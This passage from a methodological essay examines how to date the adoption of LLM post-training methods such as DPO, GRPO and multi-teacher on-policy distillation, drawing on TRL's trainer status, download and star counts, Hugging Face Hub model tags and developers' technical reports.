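Stable status is better evidence of adoption than inclusion because it depends partly on actual usage. Hugging Face describes the test as a ratio of usage to maintenance effort but gives no threshold or usage figures for individual trainers. Suppose one method has 1,000 users and takes 20 hours of upkeep a month, while another has 100 users and takes one hour. The first has 50 users per hour of upkeep and the second has 100, so the second has the stronger case for promotion despite having a tenth of the users. Low upkeep may have helped RLOO in this way. Large parts of its code match GRPO's almost line for line, which the maintainers say makes both easier to maintain, so its stable status doesn't show that many people train with it.

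Promotion may also increase use, since a trainer that will not break without notice is a safer choice for a company. If so, the promotion date falls partway through the method's spread, after enough people have taken an interest and before more cautious users have started using it.

For older methods, stable status gives no useful date. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the experimental part first appeared in version 0.24.0. Before that, new trainers went straight into the main package. DPO and GRPO were already there, so neither has a promotion date. Using the start of the formal stability promise instead would date both to 31 March 2026, although the DPO paper came out in 2023 and the GRPO paper in 2024. The split between stable and experimental is a guide to which methods have substantial use now, but it can date only those that entered through the experimental part.

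### The status of PPO, ORPO and KTO

In version 0.26.0 of Hugging Face's *TRL*, the maintainers moved nine trainers from the main package to the experimental part. Among them were PPO, KTO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. All three were still experimental in June 2026. By August KTO was stable again, but the library's trainer list still marked PPO and ORPO as experimental. The PyPI description of version 1.0.0 does not include KTO among its highlighted trainers, while the description of version 1.11.0 has an example of KTO training and a command for running it.

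KTO's demotion and return probably do not mean that people stopped using it and then came back. While KTO was experimental, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* called its promotion a high-priority task and said the code first needed reorganising to match the other core trainers. That work makes the code easier to maintain, which improves the ratio of usage to maintenance effort even if no new users arrive. Treating the latest promotion as KTO's adoption date would put adoption in mid-2026, about two years after the paper.

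The date of the demotion is also uncertain. The documentation that announced KTO's planned promotion dates its move to version 1.0, nine releases after the version given in the release notes. Both may be right, since version 0.26.0 added a warning for people who used the moved trainers, which suggests that their old code kept working for a time. A researcher would have to decide whether demotion means the move itself or the end of support for the old location.

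PPO has a longer history in the library, and a search for its name can mislead. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an early trainer called PPOTrainer. The maintainers later introduced an experimental rewrite, PPOv2, which Hugging Face's *pypi trl 0.9.3* presents as closer to OpenAI's implementation. Hugging Face then announced that it would remove PPOTrainer in version 0.12.0. The maintainers were only replacing one version of the code with the other, although the announcement alone could suggest that TRL was dropping PPO. Hugging Face's *TRL* still lists PPOTrainer in the main package for version 0.24.0. The current PPOTrainer is probably the rewrite, because the image file names in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* still contain "ppov2".

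PPO's later move to the experimental part of TRL is better evidence that its use declined, but only among TRL's users, and only relative to the work of supporting it. PPO takes a lot of work to support because its trainer has to handle the model being trained, a reference copy, a reward model and a value model (the critic). People who still want PPO may also have moved to a library that runs it at larger scale.

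Removing a recipe from a library doesn't end its use. TRL 0.24.0 deleted three trainers, including one for DDPO, a method for training image generators that the TRL blog had featured in September 2023. PyPI still lists releases back to 0.0.1, so someone with a working DDPO script can keep using an older version for years.

### Methods without a trainer

TRL covers more than 75 methods with 16 trainers because most of the methods have no trainer of their own. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* shows how to get several variants of GRPO by changing the GRPO trainer's settings. TRL supports only four of DAPO's five components, leaving out dynamic sampling. A stable GRPO trainer therefore doesn't mean that any particular variant has many users, and the date a variant became available may be the date of a single line about a new setting. A record that somebody ran the trainer doesn't show that they divided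 rewards by the group's standard deviation, because the trainer can also use the standard deviation of the whole batch.

The library has no dedicated trainer for RLVR. Users can supply their own reward functions to the GRPO trainer, and a function that checks an arithmetic answer takes one line of code. The maintainers added a ready-made accuracy check in version 0.24.0, after the GRPO trainer. That version is too late a date for RLVR's availability, because users could already write such a check themselves. The GRPO trainer's release is also the wrong date to use, because GRPO is an algorithm, while RLVR is defined by the source of the reward.

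### Five libraries compared

The 1.0 post compares TRL with eight other libraries, four of which appear below beside TRL. The figures are from 31 March 2026. TRL's maintainers compiled the comparison themselves and note that some rows are matters of judgement.

| Library | PyPI downloads a month | GitHub stars | Time since last release | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
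| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | Same day | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, DAPO and others |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months | DPO, KTO, ORPO (through TRL) | PPO (through TRL) |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months | DPO | PPO, with GRPO in development |

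One could define adoption as support in a given number of libraries. All five support PPO, four support DPO and three support GRPO, so a criterion of four libraries would count DPO as adopted and GRPO as not yet adopted. That result depends a good deal on what each library is for. veRL has no preference methods, so its lack of DPO is not evidence against DPO's adoption.

Some of the libraries depend on others. LLaMA-Factory runs DPO through TRL, so counting both libraries counts the same implementation twice. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular libraries outside the comparison, also build on TRL. Counting separate implementations would avoid double counting, but it requires reading the code.

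TRL and veRL also serve different developers. TRL can run on a single graphics processor, while veRL has much heavier infrastructure and its developers have tested it on a 671-billion-parameter model. Adding a method to TRL makes it available to individuals and small teams, while adding it to veRL reaches groups with a large cluster. Researchers should take the adoption date from the library that suits the population they are studying, because the earliest date across all libraries may come from one that hardly anyone in that population could run.

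### Downloads and stars

Downloads and stars, the two apparent candidates for the missing measure of use, rank the five libraries differently. TRL and torchtune have the most downloads, while LLaMA-Factory and veRL have the most stars. The rank correlation between downloads and stars is −0.2, compared with 0.93 between Griliches's two ways of dating the arrival of hybrid corn. Five libraries are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives no reason to think that they measure the same thing.

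PyPI counts a download each time it sends out a file, whether a person or an automated system requested it. Many software projects test their code automatically after each change, often on a fresh machine that installs every package again. A project that installs TRL this way 50 times a day adds about 1,500 downloads a month. Two thousand such projects would account for all of TRL's 3 million monthly downloads, and three would generate more than OpenRLHF's total. Packages that depend on TRL also add to its count, because installing them from PyPI normally installs TRL too.

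PyPI's download count leaves out code that developers copy from GitHub and libraries that arrive inside a container, a bundle of software that people copy as a whole. Mirrors, servers that keep their own copies of packages, can raise or lower the count. A public mirror may download every release, even if nobody uses it, while a mirror inside a company may download a release once and pass it to hundreds of engineers.

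These effects probably explain the oddest figures in the comparison. torchtune had about a hundred times as many downloads as OpenRLHF, although its last release was 11 months old and OpenRLHF's was a day old. Much of torchtune's total may come from existing projects that reinstall it automatically. OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory each had fewer than half as many monthly downloads as GitHub stars, possibly because many of their users get the code from GitHub or use a container.

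GitHub users can star a repository by clicking a button, without installing anything. A star can mean approval, or that the user wants to find the page again. People seldom remove their stars, so the total keeps rising after a library falls out of use, and older libraries have had longer to collect them. Some repository owners also buy stars to look popular. At best, stars measure attention, and they have much the same weakness as background citations.

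Even a perfect count of a library's users would not date a single method, because everyone who installs TRL gets all its trainers at once. The use of a method m through a library at time t is

Uₘ(t) = D(t) × sₘ(t)

where D(t) is the number of people using the library and sₘ(t) is the share of them who run that method. Download figures are a poor estimate of D(t) and contain nothing about sₘ(t). If a library grew from 1 million users to 3 million while a method's share fell from 30 per cent to 10, the method would have 300,000 users throughout. A jump in downloads just after the release of a new trainer is suggestive, but the same release may include improvements to supervised fine-tuning that more people wanted. The tags that TRL writes into the model cards of uploaded models do name the method, though they cover only the models that people choose to upload.

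### Private code

Hugging Face acknowledges that TRL's total usage is hard to measure, because most deployments are private and the projects that depend on it are largely invisible. This also makes stable status a limited measure of adoption, since the maintainers have to judge usage mostly from the users they can see. A company that trains many models with KTO every week but never opens an issue adds little to the case for moving KTO to stable.

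Frontier labs that train with their own code leave even less public evidence of the methods they use. A lab's engineers can implement a paper's method in a private repository and train a model with it without opening a public pull request or downloading a public package. If some of them also try TRL on a small model, their downloads look the same as anyone else's and don't show how the company trains its main products. The date a method was merged into TRL therefore sets neither an earliest nor a latest date for its use at such a lab. The lab may have invented the method and used it for a year before publishing it, or may never have used it.

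## Counts of checkpoints on Hugging Face

Developers upload some of the models they train with TRL to the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing models. TRL labels each model with its training method, and the Hub stores the date the developer created the model's repository, the folder that holds its files. Counting labelled models by month therefore gives a record of actual training, which neither citations nor library downloads provide. However, a raw count gives quick tests and finished products the same weight.

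### From a training run to a monthly count

When a developer uploads a model from a TRL trainer, the software also writes a model card with machine-readable tags at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Card for trainer_output*, an example from the GRPO trainer, has the tags "generated_from_trainer", "trl" and "grpo". The rest of the card contains a few lines of code for trying the model, a statement that it was trained with GRPO, the versions of five software packages, and citations for GRPO and TRL.

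The card is good evidence that somebody ran the GRPO trainer, because the software added the tag. It contains little else about the training. The developer kept the default name, "trainer_output", and the card has "None" where the name of the starting model should be. It doesn't list the data or the reward, so a reader can't tell whether the developer used RLVR or a learned reward model. The card has no date either, but it lists an unreleased build of TRL 0.16.0, which sets an earliest possible date. Hugging Face's *grpo output*, a newer card for a GRPO model, includes the starting model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

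The date has to come from the Hugging Face Hub. *Search the Hub* describes list_models(), a function that returns every model with a given set of tags. A researcher requests models tagged "trl" and "grpo", saves each one's name, creation date, downloads and tags, and counts how many were created each month. In *Python filter list_models() based on lastModified field*, MKABALAN asked how to get only the models changed after a certain day. The reply was that the function has no such filter, so one has to sort the results by date and stop at the chosen day.

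Quentin Gallouédec, one of TRL's maintainers, has published a script and its resulting dataset on Hugging Face. The script collects every model tagged "trl", and on 27 February 2025 the dataset held 53,781 models. When version 1.0 came out in March 2026, he wrote that over 130,000 public models had been trained with TRL.

Those totals combine all of TRL's methods. The dataset includes each model's tags, so anyone could split the earlier total by method. The Hub's search pages listed 2,044 models tagged "dpo" on 18 May 2024 and 91 tagged "GRPO" on 26 April 2025. The GRPO figure is probably far too low, because TRL writes the tag in lower case and the search seems to have matched only capitals. These pages also show when each model was last updated, which may be long after it was created.

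### What the creation date records

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on the Hub. It reports that the Hub began tracking creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every model already there. The earliest creation date in a separate dataset on Hugging Face is also 2 March 2022, at 23:29:04. A recipe whose first models appeared in 2020 or 2021 will therefore seem to have started on that day, with a burst of uploads. This makes creation dates unusable for early RLHF models, including any PPO models that people uploaded during TRL's first two years. DPO and GRPO are recent enough to be unaffected.

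Download records might help date the uploads of some older models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) comes with a weekly download history for 851,000 models that begins in June 2020. A model must have been uploaded to the Hub by the week of its first recorded download.

The false date also affects yearly totals. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, retrieved 2,942,466 public records and reported 100,576 models created in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025. If they used the Hub's dates unchanged, the 2022 figure includes every surviving model from earlier years, and these figures understate the growth since then.

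Even after March 2022, the counts for past months can change. If a developer creates a private repository and makes it public six months later, the model is added to the count for the month the repository was created. Deleted models drop out of the counts. The tags come from the current version of the card, so a developer who adds "dpo" to an old model's card adds that model to the count for an earlier month. Two researchers who run the same query a year apart will get somewhat different curves, so each should save and publish a dated copy of the results.

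Laufer and colleagues also plotted the growth of the ten largest model families by creation date. A family is a base model and all the models derived from it, directly or through other models. The plots were S-shaped, like Griliches's curves for hybrid corn, but they track the spread of base models. As with running totals of citations, the curve flattens whenever additions slow down, which may only mean that developers have moved to a newer base model. The plots also show that uploads come in waves. Developers can upload thousands of fine-tuned versions of a popular base model within months, which raises the count for every method they apply to it, even if no method's share has grown.

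### What the cards leave out

Only 67.04 per cent of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had a model card. A count of method tags from cards leaves out the rest, however they were trained. Laufer and colleagues report that nearly all models with a recorded parent or child had a card. This is partly circular, because the parent's name is usually recorded in the card's metadata, so a fine-tuned model without a card may appear unrelated to any other model.

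On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The true share of generated cards is probably higher, since the GRPO card described above contains neither phrase. Generated cards make counting easier because software spells a tag the same way every time. But as they become more common, tag counts rise even if developers train no more models. If the share of GRPO models with a tag goes from 30 to 60 per cent, the count doubles even if the use of GRPO stays the same.

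Erfan and colleagues measured how complete the documentation was for the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They ran a tool that converts each model's public record into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into the model, and scores the list out of 100. The average score was 54.31. Most of those points came from basic identification, such as the model's name and version. The fields for model-card documentation averaged only a fifth of the 30 points available.

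| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | 25.40% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The zero for training information is hard to believe, because even TRL's generated cards have a section headed "Training procedure". The tool also found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear, so the tool probably missed some information that the cards contain. The figures for datasets and papers are more plausible. They suggest that a search for models that link to a method's paper would miss most of the method's users, and that few cards contain enough information to identify a whole recipe.

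### Tests, copies and misleading names

Many uploads are experiments. One author's page lists six GRPO models from February 2025, four based on a small Qwen model and two on a small Llama model. Most have names that differ only in the training data or the number of rewards. Four of them had between 2 and 21 downloads, and the other two showed none. A class of thirty students doing the same exercise could add 180 models to the month's total. TRL's maintainers also upload tests. One model card from Gallouédec's account has the default name and lists an unreleased version of TRL. Its tags include "trl" and "sft" (supervised fine-tuning), which a company's product would also have.

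Intermediate saves can make the count too high or too low. Developers often save a model every few hundred training steps. If they upload each save to its own repository, one training run counts many times. Others put all their saves in one repository, with a subfolder for each. That repository counts once, even though the saves may come from several experiments.

Quantised copies also add to the count, although making one doesn't involve running GRPO. They store a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory, and enthusiasts make them of almost any model that attracts attention. Of the first 30 models on the Hub's search page for "GRPO", 22 were quantised copies. One model, Bellatrix-Tiny-1B-R1, appeared once in its original form and ten times as a quantised copy, from three accounts.

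Merges, which combine the weights of two or more models, cause a similar problem. Their makers may keep the tags of every model they combined, although they did no training themselves. Labels can also disappear when a developer builds on an existing model. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15 per cent of the parent-and-child pairs they examined, and the stated task in 23 per cent. They didn't measure method tags, but there is little reason to expect developers to copy those more carefully. If someone fine-tunes a DPO-trained model on new data, the new model may not keep the "dpo" tag.

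Model names are no more reliable than tags. The repository with many saved models is named "grpo", but one of its subfolders has a label beginning with "gcpo". The search page for "dpo" includes a model with KTO in its name. Another repository doesn't mention GRPO in its name, but its file of saved training settings refers to the configuration for a GRPO trainer. That file is better evidence than the name or the tag, but developers don't always upload it, and researchers must examine each repository's files to check it.

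### How TRL's popularity affects the count

A count of generated tags depends on TRL's popularity as well as the method's. In the comparison that accompanied version 1.0, Hugging Face rated how well nine libraries work with the Hub, and only TRL and LLaMA-Factory were rated "full". The table lists OpenRLHF, PRIME-RL, PipelineRL and OAT as not pushing models to the Hub, and veRL as only loading models from it. People who train with these libraries can still upload their models by hand, but they have to write the card and choose the tags themselves.

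Suppose developers publish 1,000 GRPO models in one month, and 60 per cent come from TRL. A year later they publish 2,000, but only 25 per cent come from TRL. The number of GRPO models has doubled, while the number with generated tags has fallen from 600 to 500. This could happen if developers learned GRPO on TRL and moved to veRL for larger runs.

The start of the curve has the same weakness, because TRL can't generate a tag for a method until it has a trainer for that method, even if many people have already used the method with their own code. Tag counts and library dates are therefore not independent, so their agreement on when a method took off adds less confidence than agreement between two unrelated sources would.

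One partial remedy is to divide the number of models tagged both "trl" and "grpo" by the number tagged "trl", which removes the effect of TRL's growth or decline. This ratio also gives an estimate of sₘ(t), the share of a library's users who run a given method, which download figures could not provide. The estimate covers only TRL users who upload their models.

### Weighting by downloads

Weighting each model by its downloads would stop test runs from counting as much as products. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads for about 1,500 prominent open language models. As on PyPI, automated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models, but a company can also download a model once and use it widely. According to the report, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400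 billion, because it is cheaper to run and easier to build into software.

Their Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

A model's RAM is D(m, t), its downloads in the first t days after release, divided by C₁₀(b, t), the tenth-highest download count at that age among leading models in the same size class b. Lambert and Brand use seven size classes and seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-highest count after a week was about 24,000. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads by then, which gives a RAM of about 7. After 60 days it had 6.3 million and the tenth-highest count was 1.5 million, so its RAM had fallen to about 4. Lambert and Brand compare against tenth place instead of the average because one extremely popular model can raise its class's average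 to about ten times the median.

RAM accounts for size and age well, but it probably favours recent models. The cutoffs come from models released in different years, and total downloads of the tracked models rose sixfold in the year to March 2026. A model released into that larger market can more easily match an older model's download figures.

RAM can't directly date a recipe's adoption because a recipe has no downloads of its own. A recipe could instead count as adopted when, for example, five models trained with it have reached a RAM of 1 after 30 days. That criterion would show when the recipe reached widely used models, but only if their developers disclosed using it. Large developers tend to disclose this in hand-written reports instead of tags.

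A count of models measures how often developers trained with a method, and a sum of downloads measures how often people fetched the results, so the two can give very different adoption dates. Ten thousand test models with three downloads each total 30,000 downloads, barely more than one small model needed to rank tenth in its first week. A download-weighted date therefore depends on a handful of popular releases. It is suitable for calculating a failure lag that measures public exposure, but a lag that measures how quickly developers notice a fault should be based on a count of developers.

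Weighting models by downloads also changes how one should treat quantised copies. In May 2024, the search page for "dpo" showed 2,240 downloads for CapybaraHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B and 24,700 for one of its quantised copies. A count of models should exclude the copy, because making it involved no training. But when summing downloads, excluding the copy would leave out most of the model's users, so its downloads should be added to the original's.

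### A cleaner count

Most of these errors can be partly corrected. The table shows some of these corrections applied one after another to the first 30 models on the Hub's search page for "GRPO" in April 2025.

| Rule | Models left |
|---|---|
| Count everything | 30 |
| Remove quantised copies | 8 |
| Keep one model per author and base model | 7 |
| Require more than 5 downloads | 6 |
| Require more than 100 downloads instead | 1 |

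The page sorts models by how much attention they are getting, so these proportions may not hold for the whole Hub. Still, the first rule alone removes nearly three-quarters of the list. It also removes too much, since three models from the developer alpha-ai appear only in quantised form, and removing them drops a developer who may well have run GRPO. It would be better to trace each copy to its original through the base-model tag and count that original once, even if it lost its method tag.

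Keeping one model per author and model family removes most test runs and intermediate saves. The author with six near-identical GRPO runs would count twice, once for Qwen and once for Llama. The count should use the earliest model in each family, because the aim is to date when that author began to use the method. This rule also prevents a single hobbyist with an upload script from moving the adoption date. However, a company that trains a hundred different products on one base model counts no more than a student, so the rule is suited to counting developers but not to measuring how much they train.

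The minimum number of downloads is a matter of judgement. Lambert and Brand count derived models only if they have more than five lifetime downloads, and they exclude copies in two formats for running models locally. Their count still included a burst of spam in June 2024. Erfan and colleagues used a much stricter threshold of 100, which keeps only 3.3 per cent of the Hub. Any minimum based on current totals undercounts the newest models, which have had little time to collect downloads, and so makes a method's growth appear to have just stalled. Applying the minimum at a fixed age, such as 30 days after creation, avoids this but requires regular snapshots, because the Hub's model listing gives only current figures.

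The last step is to divide the count by the number of fine-tuned models that pass the same rules. TRL's total grew about 2.4-fold between February 2025 and March 2026. The yearly figures from Erfan and colleagues imply that the whole Hub roughly doubled during 2025, so TRL's total would have risen a good deal even if its share had stayed the same.

The denominator should include adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model, because people use DPO and GRPO to train those too. It should exclude models that don't generate text. The model with the most direct descendants in the data from Laufer and colleagues was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Counting its descendants would make GRPO's share fall whenever image models became more popular, even if GRPO's use among text models hadn't changed.

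## Methods reported for openly documented models

Large developers' models rarely carry the tags that TRL writes, but many of these developers publish a technical report describing how they trained and tested a model. Others publish only a hand-written model card. These documents cover far fewer models than the Hugging Face Hub does, and they don't include students' test runs. In the blog post *Reviewing Post-Training Techniques from Recent Open LLMs*, a practitioner skims each new report because they find a technique more convincing when it has been used in a large public model than when it appears only in a standalone paper. None of the reports in that post measured what each technique contributed, so they are evidence that developers used a method, but not that it helped.

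### From reports to a date

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a list of models by a written rule, before reading any report.
2. Collect the technical report or hand-written card for each model. Generated cards belong with the checkpoint counts.
3. Record whether the developer used the recipe, and copy out the sentence that shows it.
4. Date each use by the model's release.
5. Find the first date on which the recorded uses meet the criterion, such as three developers or half of the models released in a quarter.

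The release date is exact if adoption means first use in a released model, but it is only the latest possible date for the developer's first use. If a developer first tries a recipe in March, starts the main training run in June and releases the model in October, the release date is seven months after the first trial. The model's report will seldom contain the two earlier dates. Release dates also give only a latest possible date when the criterion is a number of developers. If the reports are accurate, at least three developers had used a recipe by the time a third developer released a model reported to use it.

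### Two earlier catalogues

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) of Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, coded reports in this way to compare companies. They drew innovations from a survey of large language models and ended up with 26 that had a company among their originators and at least one adopter in their sample. The 26 include RLHF and the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They then took the ten language models with the largest training runs among those publicly documented before June 2023, such as Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA, and checked each model's paper for evidence that it used each innovation. They credited 55 adoptions to Google (not counting DeepMind), 19 to OpenAI and 13 to Meta.

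Cottier and colleagues ask readers to treat these figures with particular caution. They call their choices of innovations, origins and models somewhat arbitrary, and they found some papers ambiguous about whether the developer had used an innovation. Leaving out just one innovation, "prompting for in-context learning" (putting worked examples in a model's prompt), would make OpenAI and Meta swap places in the ranking.

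Some of their decisions would affect an adoption date more than a ranking. They left out GPT-4, PaLM-2 and GPT-3.5, whose training runs were large enough to qualify, because too little about them was public. They also counted PaLM as using instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning, because Google later produced a tuned version called FLAN-PaLM. PaLM's release date would be too early a date for that use, so release dates err late only if the coder dates the version that was trained with the method.

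*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) starts from models instead of a survey. To study how much computing power it takes to develop new methods, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An innovation counted only if the developers had implemented it, however often it was cited, though Barnett also included work that the developers cited as inspiring a modification. Because both models build on earlier ones, Barnett also covered LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. A coder who reads only the newest report can miss methods that the developer carried over without describing them again.

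This approach can find innovations that no survey lists, but two families of models are too few to show when a given share of developers had adopted an innovation. The catalogue also depends on which work the developers cited. DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own organisation's work. Barnett excluded post-training, so the catalogue has no entries for DPO, GRPO or RLVR.

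### Post-training recipes from 2022 to 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces post-training through a series of models, most of them open. The table shows part of that series. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

| Model | Release | Main steps in post-training |
|---|---|---|
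| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning, then rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
| Tulu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for reasoning, then another round of both |
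| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Six specialist models, supervised fine-tuning on their answers, one mixed GRPO stage |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, about six specialists, multi-teacher on-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists, multi-teacher on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, two iterations of multi-teacher on-policy distillation |

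Developers seldom replaced a whole recipe at once. For Llama 3, Meta kept a reward model but used it only to filter answers, and replaced Llama 2's PPO with DPO. The Tulu 3 team kept DPO and added RLVR after it.

The newest method in the table is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The developer trains several specialists, for example in mathematics and coding, and then uses them as teachers for one general model, the student. The student writes its own answer to a prompt. The teacher for that kind of prompt then supplies the probability it would have given to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. In the simplest version, the training signal for the token yₜ is

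Aₜ = log(p_teacher(yₜ) / p_student(yₜ))

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the signal is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. These changes reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text the student writes. Lambert and Timbers think developers took up the method partly because training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves one while making another worse, and partly because separate teams can train the specialists in parallel.

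The methods in the underlying reports vary more than the table shows. Xiaomi introduced and named MOPD in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). By default, MOPD adds a reward for the whole answer to the training signal, calculated with a method such as GRPO. On several benchmarks, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, rather than a specialist trained by reinforcement learning.

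According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek largely kept its V3.2 pipeline but replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation. It still trained the specialist models with GRPO, so a coder should record GRPO as used in V4 even though the last step does not use it. DeepSeek also compares teacher and student across the whole vocabulary at each position, because comparing them only on the token the student generated often makes training unstable.

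V4 also shows why release dates can't settle who used a method first. It came out three months after MiMo-V2-Flash, but DeepSeek had to train more than ten specialists before distilling them, and it credits the method to work from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek may therefore have tried MOPD before Xiaomi published its report. Adoption should be dated by the model's release rather than the date on its report, since one copy of the V4 report is dated June 2026, two months after the release.

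For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained the student with RLVR between supervised fine-tuning and distillation. Lambert and Timbers omit that stage from their summary, so anyone coding from their survey alone would miss this use of RLVR. Surveys help coders find reports, but coders still have to read the reports themselves.

*GLM-5* (2026) is harder to classify. In the final stage, the student is trained on its own answers by several teachers, with the same signal as in the formula above. The teachers are checkpoints from the model's earlier training stages, and the aim is to recover skills that later stages weakened, whereas Xiaomi and DeepSeek wanted to merge specialists. Lambert and Timbers describe the model's training as reinforcement learning in stages, with "cross-stage distillation", and remark on the same slide that MOPD isn't universal yet.

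### When a variant is still the same recipe

Other developers have changed other parts of MOPD. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and a final stage that uses only distillation, without a reward for the whole answer. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes using forward KL divergence, which weights each difference by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.

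| Model | Teachers | Comparison of teacher and student | Reward for the whole answer in the same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Mostly specialists | Reverse KL, on the token written | Yes, by default |
| GLM-5 | Its own earlier checkpoints | Reverse KL, on the token written | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Reverse KL, on the whole vocabulary | None stated |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Reverse KL, on the whole vocabulary | No |
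| Micius-Flash | Four specialists | Forward KL, on the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens and the rest as a group | None stated |

A search of these five reports for the abbreviation "MOPD" finds MiMo-V2-Flash, Solar Open 2 and Micius-Flash. It misses DeepSeek V4 because DeepSeek shortens the name to OPD. Lambert and Timbers define the method by specialist teachers and reverse KL, which includes V4 but excludes Micius-Flash. If the definition is any distillation from several teachers on the student's own answers, all five models used the method.

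The adoption date also depends on the definition. If adoption requires two developers, and only the 2026 models in Lambert and Timbers's survey are counted, MiMo-V2-Flash comes first under every definition, and the second model sets the date. That model is GLM-5 (February) under the broadest definition, DeepSeek-V4 (April) under Lambert and Timbers's own, and Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) under the definition based on the abbreviation.

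A failure lag should start when developers adopt the part of the recipe that causes the fault, so a coder needs to know which parts each developer used. *MOPD* (2026) compares two forms of the method. One uses only the token that the student wrote, and the other, called top-k, uses several candidate tokens at each position. The two performed about equally well with teachers trained from the same model as the student. With a stronger mathematics teacher from outside, training became unstable in both forms, and with top-k it collapsed around step 18. Measuring how long that failure went unnoticed would require the date when developers began to combine top-k with outside teachers, which a count of all MOPD models doesn't provide.

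Recording the parts in separate columns, as in the table, is therefore better than entering a single yes or no. A researcher can then apply any definition, or change it, without rereading the reports.

### Reports that don't mention the recipe

The survey lists two other 2026 models as having no MOPD. Microsoft states that it combined the specialists behind MAI-Thinking-1 by a different method, supervised fine-tuning on their written solutions. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, Lambert and Timbers write only that there is no mention of MOPD. This is weaker evidence, because developers leave out many things they did.

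A developer may use a method without reporting it, either to keep it from competitors or because the developer publishes very little. DeepSeek published no full report on DeepSeek-V3.1, so Lambert and Timbers had only a model card for it. Developers may also think a practice too ordinary to mention. Google restarted PaLM's training from an earlier checkpoint to get past sudden rises in the training loss. Cottier and colleagues suspected that many other developers had done the same without reporting it, so they dropped the technique from their study.

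Coding should therefore allow three answers: the developer reports using the recipe, reports using another method in its place, or reports neither. A report that describes DPO doesn't by itself justify the second answer, because the developer may also have used GRPO in a later stage. The Tulu 3 team, for example, used both DPO and RLVR.

Suppose a coder reads 20 reports. Eight state that the developer used the recipe, three state another method and nine are silent. If U is the number of stated uses, S the number of silent reports and N the total, the true share lies between two bounds:

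U / N ≤ share ≤ (U + S) / N

The share is 8/20, or 40 per cent, if none of the silent developers used the recipe, and 17/20, or 85 per cent, if all of them did. Dropping the silent developers gives 8/11, or 73 per cent, but this assumes that they used the recipe as often as the others. That figure is probably too high, because developers have more reason to describe a new method they used than to list the ones they didn't. If only one in three of the silent developers used the recipe, the share is 55 per cent.

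The gap between the bounds is S/N, which is 45 percentage points here. Reading more reports won't narrow it if the same proportion are silent. The next table extends the example to four quarters, with 20 new reports in each.

| Quarter | Use stated | Another method | Silent | Lowest share | Highest share | Share without silent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 7 | 5% | 40% | 8% |
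| 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 15% | 60% | 27% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 40% | 85% | 73% |
| 4 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 55% | 90% | 85% |

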